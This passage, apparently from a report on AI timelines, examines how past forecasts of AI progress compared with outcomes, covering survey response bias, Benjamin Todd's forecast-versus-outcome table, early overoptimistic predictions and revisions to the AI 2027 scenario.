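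Her team looked up details of people who had not replied. Women responded at about 66 percent of the overall rate, which lowered their share from about 10 percent of those invited to about 7 percent of the sample, too small a change to have moved the median much. People with a first degree from Asia responded at 84 percent of the overall rate, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. A more representative sample would therefore probably have given slightly earlier dates.

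This check covers only differences that correlate with things like sex and education. If respondents gave an event a 60 percent chance on average and those who did not reply would have given it 20 percent, the true average would be 26 percent. No such gap is known, but the check could not rule one out.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, a bias that even a perfect response rate would not remove. Grace herself writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and that readers should treat them as rough estimates.

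### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that things the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

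| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (AI researchers' median) | 2026 |

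Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so the finding suits his views. But he predicted higher scores than most of the panel on both tests in the table, and his forecasts were still far off.

The forecast about mathematics is the most relevant to AI+, because solving a famous open problem means succeeding where the best people have failed. The median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was off by nearly three decades. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of AI solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

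Experts also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems with a million-dollar prize, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30 percent or less. If the proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 counts as AI solving it, a forecast of 81 percent gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 30 percent gets 0.49, where zero is perfect.

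The misses are less independent than they look, because one wrong guess about the pace of AI progress makes many forecasts too slow at once. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd writes that his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test takes about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, so low scores can hide rapid improvement.

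Other forecasters did better over the same period. Epoch AI found that the median forecast in a survey about 2025 put the best FrontierMath score at 40 percent by the end of the year, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters came fairly close on two other tests but were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes forecasters who were about right on benchmarks in 2025 but underestimated revenue. Their median date for when AI would be better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, 20 years earlier than the 2026 panel's date for AGI.

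AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. The 2016 survey asked about 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events up to 2023 and found that the fairest overall verdict was "just right". Todd also says most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

### Forecasts that came too soon

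Chalmers listed several early predictions in his 2010 paper. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Eliezer Yudkowsky once predicted a singularity by 2021, but neither happened. The novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Those two predictions could still come true.

Thorstad warns that growth curves can flatten, citing world population. It grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model extended the curve to an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and about eight billion people are alive today. AI capability curves could also flatten, but a wrong forecast date is poor evidence that they will. Good's forecast for 2000 was wrong, but machines could still surpass people later. Forecasts that underestimated progress show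 that it was faster than expected, not that it will continue in every ability.

A more recent example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75 percent, at which a year of predicted progress takes 16 months.

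In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, at some point in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds because of METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind that estimate.
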